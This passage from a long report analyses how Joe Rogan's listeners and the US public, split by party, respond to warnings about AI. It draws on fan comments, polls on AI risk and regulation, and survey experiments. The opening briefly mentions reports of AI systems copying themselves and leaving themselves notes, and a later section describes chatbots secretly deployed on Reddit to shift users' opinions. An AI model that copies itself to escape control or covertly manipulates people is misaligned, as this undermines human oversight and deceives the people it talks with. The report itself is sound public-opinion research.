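Rogan may also have changed his mind. Between November 2024 and June 2025 he came across reports of AI systems copying themselves and leaving themselves notes, and he brought these up on the show more than once. Someone who had thought of AI as an ordinary product might oppose federal control of it in November and want some oversight by June. If Rogan's view changed this way, he was responding to new evidence about AI and could have kept the same opinion of the regulators.

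Or Rogan may simply agree with whoever his guest is. He seemed to agree with Andreessen when he had him on the show, but he told Yampolskiy that Andreessen's side of the argument didn't convince him. Listeners would then be hearing the guests' opinions with Rogan's approval added. This explanation works less well for the ban, which Rogan seems to have raised himself, and for his remarks to Morril, a comedian with no obvious stake in the debate.

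Rogan did not have to judge a detailed plan for a federal agency with the power to block a new model in any of the eight passages. Amodei's November 2026 plan would be a hard case for him because it would restrain the companies he fears but comes from an executive with a great deal of money in AI. By the rule Rogan applied in 2025, Amodei's warning deserves extra weight if a slowdown would cost Amodei's company money, but very little if Sacks is right that the regulations would protect it from competitors.

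## What listeners wrote in comments and fan forums

People have reacted to Rogan's AI episodes on YouTube, Instagram, Reddit and X, but no researcher appears to have studied those reactions systematically. Reporters for sports and entertainment sites chose most of the examples that are easy to find, so any pattern in them is only an impression. The press seems to have quoted no listeners on the Harris brothers or Roman Yampolskiy, whose warnings were among the most detailed. Gizmodo's article about the Yampolskiy episode drew 151 comments, but those came from readers of a technology site.

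### Suspicion of rich guests

In his November 2024 episode, Marc Andreessen accused Biden's officials of trying to control AI. If the claim about Rogan's audience is right, much of it should have welcomed that accusation, but five of the seven Instagram comments in EssentiallySports' *I No Longer Believe Anything I Hear on This Show* were hostile. One person wrote, "Right-wing Joe with his right-wing billionaire propaganda." Another complained about "yet another venture capitalist" and guessed that JD Vance, Elon Musk or Peter Thiel had recommended him.

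The first commenter used both "right-wing", a political label, and "billionaire", which could express distrust of anyone powerful, so the remark fits either explanation. The second, who had apparently not listened yet, was sarcastically looking forward to hearing about working-class issues. Rogan's caption on the post mentioned government control of businesses and people losing their bank accounts over their politics, but not AI, so anyone who replied to the caption alone was reacting to the guest or to Rogan, not to a warning about AI.

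Conservative bloggers were much more receptive. In *Is It Still a Conspiracy Theory If It's True* (2024), a Power Line blogger had never listened to the show before seeing a clip from the Marc Andreessen episode. In the clip, Rogan asked what a person does after a meeting like the one Andreessen had described, and Andreessen answered, "You endorse Donald Trump." The blogger then watched the whole episode over a couple of days. In Hot Air's *Must Listen Marc Andreessen on Joe Rogan* (2024), another blogger recommended the episode before finishing it and wrote scornfully about ceding control to "the transnational elite."

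The same episode pleased two conservative bloggers and annoyed people who thought Rogan had become too right-wing, which fits the idea that people judge by political side. But the bloggers may have liked Andreessen's argument for its own sake, since conservatives already disliked Biden's rules. The clip also included both the warning and the endorsement of Trump, so it is impossible to tell which appealed to the Power Line writer.

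Musk gave an even more clearly political warning in early 2025, when he told Rogan that an all-powerful "woke nanny AI" would be miserable to live under. Rogan was more hopeful and wondered whether an objective AI could help with corruption and the distribution of wealth. None of the six reactions that EssentiallySports quoted from r/JoeRogan, the show's main Reddit forum, addressed Musk's warning. One person was amazed that Rogan would discuss the distribution of wealth with the world's richest man. Another joked about Rogan's grasp of the technology, writing "Joe thinks AI is a genie," which mocked his hopes for AI rather than his fears.

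Only one of the 13 comments on the Andreessen and Musk episodes, the one about the genie, mentions AI. The others are about Rogan, his guests or whether the episode was any good. They show something about whom the commenters trusted but almost nothing about how dangerous they thought AI was.

In December 2025, an X user warned about AI in a reply criticizing Rogan, who had suggested on Jesse Michels's podcast that Jesus could return as an artificial intelligence. BroBible's *Joe Rogan’s Take On Jesus Returning As Artificial Intelligence Is Getting Torched* quotes the reply, which had 4,800 likes. The user accused Rogan of "manufacturing consent for the billionaire-driven AI agenda," predicted that this agenda would devastate the working class, and called him a con artist who only pretended to be anti-establishment. Rogan's listeners are supposed to like this kind of populist language, but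 neither the user nor the people who liked the reply were necessarily listeners.

### Fear, confidence and calls for rules

The plainest example of fear came after someone used AI, in about 2023, to make a fake episode in which Rogan interviewed Sam Altman. Rogan shared it with the comment "This is going to get very slippery, kids." According to EssentiallySports' *Elon Was Right Again*, some fans were scared, some joked, and one wrote that Elon was right again, crediting Musk for an earlier warning. Musk had not yet endorsed Trump. The fans had just seen a convincing fake, so their reaction fits the idea that people respond to the danger itself.

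A fake Rogan interview with Trump got a lighter reception. EssentiallySports' *After Joe Rogan Sends Out Warning for Fear of Being Replaced* quotes a fan who repeated the fake Trump's boast about building walls.

Other listeners were enthusiastic about AI. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, came on the show in December 2025, and soAsian (2025) started a thread about the episode, *Joe Rogan Experience #2422*, on SemiWiki's forum for the chip industry. One person replied that anyone listening to only one podcast before the end of the year should choose this one. A SemiWiki blogger listened twice and shared Huang's confidence in AI. People who work with chips have good reason to be pleased about AI, so they may be no more typical of Rogan's audience than his angriest critics are.

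Listeners asking for regulation are harder to find. The nearest example is Michael_2358's post about the proposed ban on state AI laws. Michael_2358 suspected venture capitalists who supported Trump, which could reflect dislike of Trump's side, distrust of rich investors or both.

Fear of censorship came up mainly in an argument about r/JoeRogan itself. In November 2025 its moderators banned political posts but still allowed political comments under other posts. Members called this an attack on free speech. 404 Media's *Joe Rogan Subreddit Bans 'Political Posts' But Still Wants 'Free Speech'* reports that several accused the moderators of protecting Trump and other guests named in files about Jeffrey Epstein, the late financier and sex offender. Some of the people most worried about censorship on this forum were Trump's critics, so complaints about it are not a reliable sign that a commenter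 is conservative.

### Who writes on r/JoeRogan

The forum had about 1.5 million subscribers in early 2025, and many of them were tired of hearing Rogan praise Musk. One complained that Rogan's "anti-elite billionaire friends" were turning into the swamp they hated, according to The Daily Beast's *Joe Rogan Fans Are Done With His Elon Musk Obsession*.

This hostility was not new. Rowles (2024), in *A Tale of Two Libertarians*, described clicking on one r/JoeRogan post out of curiosity and then having Reddit recommend more. Rowles had no interest in the show but kept reading because the posts were so negative. Members often asked whether the subreddit had become a "hate sub." The moderator who announced the politics ban had complained that many people came to push an agenda and cared little about Rogan or his show.

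Some critics wrote about how much they used to enjoy the podcast, and they may still listen or have stopped only recently. Rogan also has defenders, and Sportskeeda's *COVID broke his brain* describes fans arguing with each other over his move toward the Republicans. But the estimate based on Pew's figures is that Trump's firmest supporters make up more than half of the people who regularly get news from the show, so a forum where much of the discussion attacks Rogan for supporting Trump can't be a fair sample of that audience.

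Bans by other forums may also have affected who posted in r/JoeRogan. Huggins reported in *Anime subreddits are banning Joe Rogan fans* that at least two Reddit communities, one for fans of the cartoon *Sailor Moon*, had banned people just for taking part in r/JoeRogan. Someone who valued those communities would have had a reason to avoid r/JoeRogan, whatever they thought of Rogan.

Reddit users also tend to be gloomy about AI in general. *Excitements and Concerns in the Post-ChatGPT Era*, a 2023 analysis of Reddit comments, found more negative than positive comments in several large technology forums, including r/technology and r/Futurology. A frightened comment on r/JoeRogan might therefore reflect this general gloom more than anything Rogan's guests said.

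Some commenters may be bots. EssentiallySports' *Joe Rogan Sets Alarm Bells Ringing on AI Bots Secretly Manipulating Americans* reports that University of Zurich researchers secretly ran AI chatbots on Reddit to see whether they could change users' opinions, and that Rogan shared the news with his followers. The 13 bots adapted their arguments to personal information about the users they were answering (EssentiallySports' *Joe Rogan Really Scared About AI Disruption*). Nobody has shown that bots distorted the discussion of Rogan's AI episodes, but a reader would have had trouble noticing if they had.

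The politics ban also makes it harder to compare years. In July 2025, a post about Yampolskiy could propose an AI law without breaking the forum's rules, but after November a moderator might have removed it. Gizmodo's *Joe Rogan Subreddit Bans ‘Political’ Posts, Sends Fans Into Fits of Confusion* raised the same doubt about a thread on legislation affecting CBD drinks. Fewer posts about AI laws in 2026 would not necessarily mean that members had lost interest.

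### How a small minority can dominate the comments

YouTube would probably be a better place to look than Reddit, since people comment there directly under the episode. But very few viewers do so. The Huang episode had 3.4 million views by July 2026, nearly twice the channel's average of 1.8 million, according to OutlierKit's *PowerfulJRE YouTube channel analysis*. There seems to be no published count of its comments. vidIQ's *PowerfulJRE YouTube Channel Stats* (2025) gives the whole channel an engagement rate of 2.73%, without defining it. Such rates usually compare likes and comments with views. If this one does, and the Huang episode was typical, the total would be

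3,400,000 × 0.0273 ≈ 93,000 likes and comments

Clicking "like" is much easier than writing a comment, so comments were probably a small part of that total. Views also count some people more than once and leave out everyone who listened on Spotify or Apple.

A low comment rate wouldn't matter much if contented and annoyed viewers were equally likely to comment. But suppose that 30% of the episode's views came from people who distrusted Huang, and that they left six comments per 1,000 views while everyone else left one. The distrustful viewers would write about 6,120 comments and the others about 2,380, so 72% of the comments would come from people who accounted for only 30% of the views. These rates are invented, but nobody knows the real ones, and without them nobody can tell from the comments what share of viewers distrusted Huang.

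Likes are weak evidence of what listeners think. YouTube usually shows popular comments first, so an early joke can collect thousands of likes while a later, more thoughtful comment goes unread. A like is also hard to interpret. People who liked the X post about Rogan and billionaires may have feared for workers' jobs, disliked Rogan or just enjoyed the insult.

A video's subject also affects who watches and how many comments it gets. *Exploring Societal Concerns and Perceptions of AI* (2025), a study of YouTube videos, found that controversial and ethical issues, such as AI art and unregulated technology, attracted many comments. Speculation about the future tended to draw viewers who already knew a good deal about AI. If an episode about a company's misconduct got more comments than one about extinction, that could be because different people watched it rather than because listeners care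 more about blame than danger.

### How a researcher could turn comments into evidence

A researcher would first need a random sample of all the comments on each episode, including the ones nobody liked. *From Information to Affirmation* (2022), a study of product reviews on YouTube, drew 2,500 comments at random from ten sets and labeled them by hand as positive, negative or neither, with the last group including jokes, insults and questions. Applying this method to 250 comments from each of ten Rogan episodes would be manageable and would give a margin of error of about 6 percentage points for each episode. The results would describe only commenters, who aren't a random sample of listeners.

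The sample should include no more than one comment from each account, because a few frequent commenters could otherwise fill a large part of a small sample. *AudienceView* (2024), which presents a tool that helps journalists sort YouTube comments by topic, lists a channel's most positive "superfans" from among people with at least 200 comments. Replies should be handled separately, because two people arguing can write dozens of them. In *YouTube Chatter* (2019), a comparison of political and other channels, the share of comments with any reply was very small on most channels but much higher on the left-wing Young Turks.

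Labeling comments as positive or negative would not be enough to test the claim about AI warnings. The labels would have to separate the danger, the blame, the remedy and the speaker, as they do here for four of the comments already quoted:

| Comment | Is AI dangerous? | Who is to blame? | What should be done? | View of the speaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Elon was right again" | Apparently yes | Not stated | Not stated | Trusts Musk |
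| "Right-wing Joe with his right-wing billionaire propaganda" | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Distrusts Rogan and Andreessen |
| "Joe thinks AI is a genie" | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Doubts Rogan's understanding |
| The X post about a "billionaire-driven AI agenda" | Yes, for workers | Billionaires, with Rogan's help | Not stated | Distrusts Rogan |

All four comments show an attitude toward a speaker, and none proposes a remedy. If a random sample looked similar, researchers could use comments to help learn whom people trust, but could learn almost nothing from them about which laws people want.

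One comment may also need several labels. *Why They Disagree* (2025) used a language model to sort 1,943 conclusions that speakers had reached about AI risk, and more than half of the conclusions covered two or three topics. One speaker was optimistic about extinction risk but pessimistic about the reliability of current systems, a difference that a single score for "worry about AI" would have hidden.

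Two people should label each comment independently, without knowing which guest it was about unless the text reveals it. Otherwise, someone who expects Rogan's fans to hate regulation may read sarcasm into a sincere request for it. The labelers would still usually have to guess the commenter's party, which is a serious weakness in a test of political judgment.

Andreessen's appearances offer a way around part of that problem, because his politics changed and his profession didn't. He had been on the show twice before November 2024, and EssentiallySports notes that he used to back Democrats, including Barack Obama and Hillary Clinton. A researcher could compare the comments on his earlier episodes with those from 2024, then subtract the change for other technology investors whose politics had stayed the same. Suppose hostile comments about Andreessen rose from 20% to 55%, while those about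 the other investors rose from 20% to 35%. The difference would be

(55 − 20) − (35 − 20) = 20 percentage points

Those 20 points could come from his new political side or from what he said, since he talked much more about politics in 2024. Counting only the comments about his views on technology would make the comparison fairer, if there were enough of them.

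## What national polls show about party and AI

Pollsters usually ask people which party they support, while a researcher reading YouTube comments has to guess. In 2023, Republicans were more worried about AI than Democrats were. By late 2026, Democrats were more worried on most measures, though most Republicans also wanted the government to do more about AI. None of these polls reported results for Rogan's listeners.

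### How the party gap reversed

Pew has asked Americans almost every year since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or both equally. In 2023, 59% of Republicans and 46% of Democrats were more concerned than excited. By June 2025, the figures were 50% and 51% (Anderson and Bishop, 2025, *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*). Each party's figures include independents who lean toward it.

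AP-NORC, a polling center run by the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago, asked 2,140 adults a different question in September 2026. In that poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said AI was developing too quickly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

Republicans haven't necessarily become more worried since 2025, even though 54% is higher than 50%. In Pew's 2025 survey, 38% of all adults were equally concerned and excited, and a person with those mixed feelings could easily tell AP-NORC that AI is moving too fast.

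Comparing the gap between the parties within each poll is safer. Republicans were ahead by 13 points in 2023, Democrats by one point in June 2025 and by 22 points in September 2026. But the 2026 question about speed was partly about whether to slow down, and Trump had just rejected a slowdown, so some of the 22 points may reflect disagreement over policy rather than a difference in fear.

### Does the gap follow the party in power?

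The reversal could mean that people worry less about AI when their own party holds the White House. Republicans fit this explanation fairly well, because their worry fell 9 points between 2023 and June 2025, a period in which Trump replaced Biden. But some of that drop may have come before Trump took office.

Democrats fit this pattern less well. The share of Democrats who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 31% in 2021 to 51% in 2025, but 15 of those 20 points came by 2023, while a Democrat was president. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and a sudden jump in what AI could do is a simpler explanation for most of the rise.

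Control of the White House seems to matter more for trust in the government, presumably because people answering such questions are thinking partly about who runs it. In a Pew survey in March 2025, two months after Trump's inauguration, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, while 33% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats trusted the European Union to do so. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Democrats were also less confident than Republicans that the US government could regulate AI, a reversal since 2024.

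Democrats and Republicans disagreed far more about who should regulate AI than about whether it needed more regulation in a survey by the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center. In February and March 2026, the center asked 1,330 adult citizens whether the government had regulated AI too little and whether Kamala Harris would have handled AI regulation better than Trump. According to ScienceBlog's *Most Americans Think AI Will Make Their Lives Worse*, 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans said "too little," a gap of 24 points. The gap on whether Harris would have done better was 65 points.

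That 65-point gap was the smallest on any issue in the survey. The gap was 75 points on immigration and 76 on inflation. About a quarter of people thought Harris and Trump would have done roughly the same job on AI, compared with 7% on immigration.

The Annenberg center repeated the regulation question in June and July. Between the two surveys, Trump signed an order on voluntary testing and forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. The share of Republicans who said the government had done too little was 58%, up from 53% (Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2026). The rise could be chance, since each survey included only about 500 Republicans. But there was no sign of the fall that would be expected if Republicans took their opinions from Trump and felt the government was now doing enough.

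Opinions of AI companies have also moved with politics. OpenAI's reputation score was one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026, according to an Axios Harris poll reported by The Washington Times (2026). Nvidia, Meta and X also became relatively more popular with Republicans. Anthropic, which Harris included for the first time in 2026, had a one-point gap. Earlier that year, Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products because the company wouldn't allow their use for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans.

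People seem to be judging companies by their relationship with Trump, although Anthropic is a single case with no earlier score for comparison. If so, a warning that blames OpenAI may now annoy some Republicans who would have enjoyed it in 2024. Right-leaning listeners may therefore welcome attacks on some big technology companies but not others.

### How dangerous each party thinks AI is

The parties are closer on the danger itself. In a Politico poll of more than 2,000 adults in September 2026, 70% of Harris voters and 60% of Trump voters saw at least a moderate chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) also reports that 17% of Americans were "almost certain" it could, with Harris and Trump voters equally represented. Only 26% of the public thought AI executives' warnings about extinction were a marketing stunt.

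The gap was similar in an April 2025 poll by political scientists at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, in which 60% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans believed AI would threaten the future of humanity (Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues, *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*).

In some polls, Republicans are more worried about AI than Democrats. In June 2026, Narrative Strategies, a public affairs firm, asked registered voters to pick their concerns about AI from a list. Half of Republicans chose humans losing control of powerful systems, compared with 44% of Democrats. The firm interviewed about 460 people from each party, so chance could explain the difference. Still, Republicans probably don't generally think of runaway AI as a left-wing story.

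Party matters more for people's worries about their own jobs. Half of employed Democrats in the first Annenberg survey were worried about losing work or hours to AI, compared with 32% of Republicans. That could be because the two parties' supporters tend to do different jobs.

The wording of a question can change the answer more than party does. In September 2026, 73% of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). But people can be concerned about something they consider unlikely. When pollsters for the magazine *The Argument* asked 3,008 registered voters about the likelihood, 27% said AI would probably cause human extinction.

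Very few of those voters treated AI as a political priority. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) reports that only 6% of the whole sample named AI as one of their top two issues. Those voters may think the danger is distant or doubt that voting will help. An audience could therefore accept a guest's warning about extinction without caring much what Congress does about it.

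Quinnipiac found that 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm, and 33% about AI agents doing harm on their own. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worry about models harming people on their own, but generally want development slowed rather than stopped. A warning that blames humans rather than AI itself may therefore appeal to a larger audience for reasons unrelated to party.

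The party gaps are about 10 points or less on existential danger and closer to 20 on trust in the government. This favors the weak version of the claim, that politics affects trust and remedies more than fear. But Republican leaders have disagreed publicly about the danger. If they all began calling it a hoax, as Trump has, the gap in fear could grow.

### Distrust of both companies and government

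In Quinnipiac's poll, 74% of adults had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and only 3% had a lot. Other Pew figures suggest that Americans trust the government no more than the companies. According to The Next Web (2026), 67% have little or no confidence that the government can regulate AI effectively, and 59% have little or none that US companies can develop it responsibly.

These results fit the rival explanation that people distrust all powerful institutions. Yet most Americans want the government to regulate AI companies, even though they trust neither. They may think a regulator will probably do a poor job but still prefer it to none. They may also want somebody independent to do the checking. Quinnipiac found 86% support for making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development.

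Neither party has persuaded the public that it would handle AI better. In AP-NORC's poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% said neither could do a good job. In July 2026, 51% of adults agreed with neither party's AI policies, according to Pew Research Center (2026).

Pollsters who leave less room for "neither" get contradictory results. In mid-September, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reported a small Republican lead in a New York Times/Siena poll. A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* reported a significant Democratic advantage. Both results could come from voters with no firm opinion choosing the party they usually support.

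Only 31% of adults approved of how Trump was dealing with AI, and 67% disapproved, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). A podcast guest who criticizes his AI policy is therefore expressing a common opinion, though Trump's firmest supporters, who make up much of Rogan's news audience, may not share it.

### Republican support for rules

Most Republicans support regulating AI, even when the proposed rules are fairly strict. This suggests that calls for regulation don't automatically make them suspicious.

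In May 2026, Fox News polled 1,002 registered voters on whether AI regulation should prioritize protecting the public or promoting innovation. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports that Republicans chose protection by a wide margin. A Democratic firm and a Republican firm ran the poll together, which makes deliberate bias toward either party unlikely.

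In June, eight days after Trump signed his order on voluntary testing, the AI Policy Institute (AIPI) polled people on a more specific rule that would require a formal government review of the most advanced models before companies could release them widely. Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?* reports that majorities of Republicans, Democrats and independents supported it.

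AIPI campaigns for stronger AI safety policy, so it has a reason to choose questions that people are likely to answer its way. AIPI's *AI Crosstabs* (2026) reports a sample of 1,007 likely voters from online panels, including 339 Republicans. The margin of error for a group that size is about 5 points, too small to put the Republican majority in doubt. The Institute for Family Studies, which opposes preemption, also runs AI surveys. Polls from organizations that don't campaign on AI policy are more useful for checking whether the support is real.

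| Poll | What people supported | Republicans or Trump voters | Democrats or Harris voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eichen and colleagues, April 2025 | Strict government regulation of AI | 54% | 66% |
| Balara, May 2026 | Protecting the public ahead of promoting innovation | 77% | 83% |
| Star-Telegram, on AIPI's June 2026 poll | Formal review before release | 64% | 76% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026 | The view that government has regulated AI too little | 58% | 80% |
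| Landymore, on Politico's September 2026 poll | A pause in AI development | 44% | 58% |

Republican support is lower than Democratic support in every row, but a majority of Republicans support everything except a pause. Trump voters still favored a pause over continuing to build powerful AI for its benefits, by 44% to 40%, and Harris voters favored one by 58% to 28%.

In Politico's May 2026 poll, only 13% of Trump voters said the federal government should leave AI to the market, according to *Poll* (2026), an article about divisions over Trump's AI agenda. About three in four wanted either strict regulation or broad principles for companies to follow. That figure may overstate the demand for tough rules, since many opponents of new regulation could accept broad principles.

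Quinnipiac's figures for all adults also put a limit on how many Republicans can be hostile to safety standards. Only 9% of adults opposed them. Suppose 30% of the sample were Republicans and every single opponent was one of them. Then the share of Republicans opposed would be

9 ÷ 30 = 30%

The true figure is almost certainly lower, because some of the opponents must have been Democrats or independents. The same calculation is useless for trust in AI executives, because the upper limit it gives is too high. About 24% of adults had some trust in them, which would amount to 80% of Republicans if all of those adults were Republicans.

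Eichen and colleagues reported that party had no significant effect on support for regulation once they adjusted for ideology, race, education, sex, income and age. Adjusting for ideology makes this finding less impressive, because ideology is a large part of what makes someone a Republican, and the adjustment removes much of the difference that party might explain. A listener who dislikes regulation because he is conservative is still reacting politically.

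Broad Republican support for the proposals in the table is strong evidence against the claim that any call for regulation draws suspicion from the right. Some calls could still do so, depending on who makes them and what they mention. These proposals named no politician and didn't mention misinformation, bias or a new agency. A Republican who likes "formal review" in a poll might turn against it when a Democratic senator describes it on a podcast.

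### Where China changes the answer

Republicans are more reluctant than Democrats to accept rules that could make the United States lose its lead in AI. In AP-NORC's poll, similar shares of both parties wanted the government to keep AI under human control, protect workers and promote innovation. But Republicans cared more about economic growth and competition with countries such as China, while Democrats cared more about limiting environmental harm.

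*China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that 63% of people in Politico's September poll saw a real possibility of AI destroying humanity, but they were divided over whether to slow down if it meant falling behind. Trump voters were especially keen to stay ahead.

Many Republicans doubt that the United States is ahead of China in AI. According to Pew Research Center (2026), 17% of Republicans in June 2026 thought the United States had more advanced AI, and 30% thought China did. Among Democrats, the figures were 9% and 43%. Someone who believes China already leads may see slowing down as giving up, or may conclude that the race is going badly and an agreement would be worth having.

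An international agreement would be hard to sell to Republicans. In the Fox News poll, six in ten Republicans wanted the United States to act independently on AI regulation, while six in ten Democrats wanted it to coordinate with other countries. Right-leaning listeners would probably support a guest who called for American testing of American models more than one who called for a treaty, even if both described the same danger. That preference could reflect a sincere view about foreign policy as easily as suspicion of the speaker.

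### Local officials agreed more on impacts than on policy

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) compares expectations and policy preferences more directly. The researchers surveyed 524 elected officials from counties, towns and cities in spring 2022, and put the same questions to a separate sample of 504 in spring 2023. They asked what AI would do to society between 2025 and 2050 and which policies would be beneficial.

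Republicans and Democrats expected much the same from AI. After adjustment for age, sex, education and other factors, they differed clearly on only two of 17 possible impacts, physical health and quality of life, and Republicans were slightly more pessimistic than Democrats on both.

On policy, by contrast, the parties differed clearly on 13 of 15 proposals, and Democrats were more supportive each time. They also differed on the general statement that the government should regulate AI. The researchers scored answers from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree) and coded Democrats as 0, independents as 1 and Republicans as 2. Each step toward the Republicans lowered support by 0.363 points, so the estimated difference between a Democrat and a Republican was

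2 × 0.363 ≈ 0.73 points

on a scale four points long.

Republican and Democratic officials differed most over a universal basic income, higher corporate taxes and wage subsidies. The parties disagreed about taxes and welfare long before ChatGPT, so these answers are little evidence of what officials think about AI. The gap was smaller, but still clear, on rules to make AI systems safe, robust and fair. Eighty percent of officials supported stricter data privacy, with no clear difference between the parties.

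Between 2022 and 2023, support for regulating AI rose from 43% to 68% among Republicans and from 75% to 84% among Democrats. Biden was president throughout, so Republican support grew even though Democrats would have been in charge of the regulation. The release of ChatGPT is the most likely reason for the increases, which supports the idea that people respond to the technology itself. However, the researchers couldn't rule out chance as the reason support grew faster among Republicans.

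These officials are a poor match for Rogan's listeners. About 80% of those who gave their age were born in 1970 or earlier, and people who hold office probably know their party's positions better than most voters do. They also answered before Biden's order and Trump's return. But the distinction between impacts and policy is useful because the same people answered questions about both. Their answers suggest that a Republican can share a Democrat's expectations about AI but reject the Democrat's solution.

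### What age and sex add

Young adults have become more worried about AI under both presidents. In Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), 55% of people under 30 are more concerned than excited, up from 31% in 2021. Among people aged 30 to 49, the range that includes the median age of Rogan's audience, the figure is 51%. Almost three-quarters of people under 30 expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years.

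The evidence that young people want tougher rules is less clear. In the Fox News poll, 69% of voters under 30 considered AI regulation urgent, compared with 84% of those 65 and over. They were also less likely to put protecting the public ahead of innovation (66% versus 88%). In the June–July Annenberg survey, however, 74% of people under 30 thought the government had done too little, slightly more than in any older group. Fox polled only registered voters, and both age groups were small, so neither result is conclusive.

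Men seem more optimistic than women. In Pew's June 2026 survey, 18% of men and 7% of women thought the United States was ahead of China in AI. Among the local officials, men expected more benefits from AI than women did and were less supportive of taxing companies' use of robots.

Views of AI also differ among Republicans. In a spring 2026 Fox News poll, 53% of Republicans had a favorable opinion of AI, compared with 43% of all voters. Among Republicans who identified with Trump's MAGA movement, the figure was 57%. Rogan's audience includes many firm Trump supporters, so it could be friendlier to AI than its youth would suggest. Results for young Republican men would be the most helpful here, but pollsters rarely publish them.

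### Why party results can't stand in for listeners

AP-NORC found that 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast, but that doesn't establish that about 54% of Rogan's Republican listeners think so. In a Pew survey, 22% of Republicans said they regularly got news from his show. If about a fifth of Republicans listen to him, their views could differ from those of Republicans overall.

If 540 of 1,000 Republicans say "too fast" and 200 of the 1,000 listen to Rogan, all 200 listeners could be among the 540 or among the other 460. The share of listeners who say "too fast" could therefore be anything from 0% to 100%.

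The same point can be written as an equation. If *L* is the share among Republican listeners and *N* is the share among other Republicans, then

0.54 = 0.2 × *L* + 0.8 × *N*

*N* has to be 67.5% if *L* is 0%, and 42.5% if *L* is 100%. Either figure for the other Republicans would be unsurprising in a poll, so the total alone can't rule out either extreme for *L*.

A larger majority doesn't necessarily show what listeners think. In the Fox News poll, 77% of Republicans put protecting the public first, and the 23% who didn't could still include every listener. A poll sets a minimum level of agreement among listeners only when more than 80% of Republicans agree. At 90%, at least half of the listeners would have to agree.

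Rogan's Republican listeners are unlikely to be unanimous. A researcher might reasonably assume that they differ from other Republicans by no more than 15 points. The share of listeners who say "too fast" would then be between 42% and 66%, so the researcher still couldn't tell whether most listeners held that view.

Adjusting for age and sex would narrow the range if pollsters published the necessary breakdowns. It wouldn't account for the distrust of experts and official sources that Stecula and his colleagues found in Rogan's audience. That distrust could lead listeners to fear AI more because they doubt official assurances, or to dismiss warnings about it because they doubt experts.

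## Experiments that separate the message from the messenger

A podcast listener hears a warning together with who is giving it and whom they blame. When Roman Yampolskiy was on the show, he predicted disaster, but he also had a scientist's credentials, attacked AI companies and had Rogan's agreement. If listeners believed him, any of these could be the reason.

Randomized experiments can separate these reasons, but no published experiment appears to have tested an AI warning on Rogan's listeners. Researchers have tested parts of the question, mostly by varying what people hear about AI without naming a speaker, or by varying the speaker on subjects other than AI.

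### Statements about AI without names

In a survey the Institute for Family Studies published in January 2026, Toscano and Stone showed almost 6,200 Americans statements about AI from five prominent people, in random order and without the speakers' names.

| Hidden speaker | Gist of the statement | Voters who agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Pope Leo XIV | People who build AI must cultivate moral discernment | 60% |
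| Josh Hawley | AI works against the working man and serves a rich and powerful elite | 44% |
| Sam Altman | AI will improve life enormously by speeding up science | 38% |
| David Sacks | The government should cut red tape so that American companies win | 35% |
| Marc Andreessen | AI may be civilization's best creation, and developing it is a moral obligation | 32% |

Hawley's attack on an elite did better than Andreessen's praise of AI, which 31% disagreed with. But the two statements differ in much more than blame. Someone who happily uses AI every day could still disagree that developing it is a moral obligation. No version of Hawley's statement left out the elite, so it isn't clear how much the blame helped. The pope blamed nobody and got the most agreement, perhaps because few people oppose moral discernment.

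Because the names were hidden, this tests the frame, not the effect of knowing who said it. If the names had been shown, a Democrat who agreed that AI serves a rich elite might have hesitated on learning that a Republican senator said it, and a Republican might have liked the line more.

The same survey included a randomized experiment. Toscano and Stone asked each person about either the Republican or the Democratic candidate for their district in 2026, and said the candidate wanted to do one of three things: make AI companies liable for harm to children, limit state regulation of AI, or speed up permits for power plants serving data centers. People then said whether this position made them more or less likely to vote for the candidate.

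Trump voters and Harris voters both favored candidates who supported liability. On preemption, Republican-leaning voters differed by state. In the 17 states where Trump did best in 2024, they reacted very negatively to a Republican candidate who wanted to limit state AI laws, but in the most Democratic states they favored one. One possible reason is that Republicans in red states trust their own legislatures to write AI laws, while those in blue states want the federal government to overrule theirs. If so, they were judging the remedy by who would control it, which fits the weak version of the claim.

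The Institute for Family Studies opposes preemption, so this finding supports its position. Its summary also goes further than the results. According to *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism*, these voters will oppose Republicans who push policies to accelerate AI. But according to the full report, the penalty in red states for supporting faster power plant permits is extremely modest at most.

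Random assignment makes the comparison between positions fair, but the researchers also divided people by state and politics:

3 groups of states × 2 political leanings × 2 candidate parties × 3 positions = 36 groups

The 6,200 participants averaged about 170 per group, few enough for chance to produce a striking result or two. People are also poor judges of what would change their vote, and Toscano and Stone advise treating those answers with caution. Nobody in the experiment was asked how dangerous AI was after learning a candidate's position.

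### What a president's name adds

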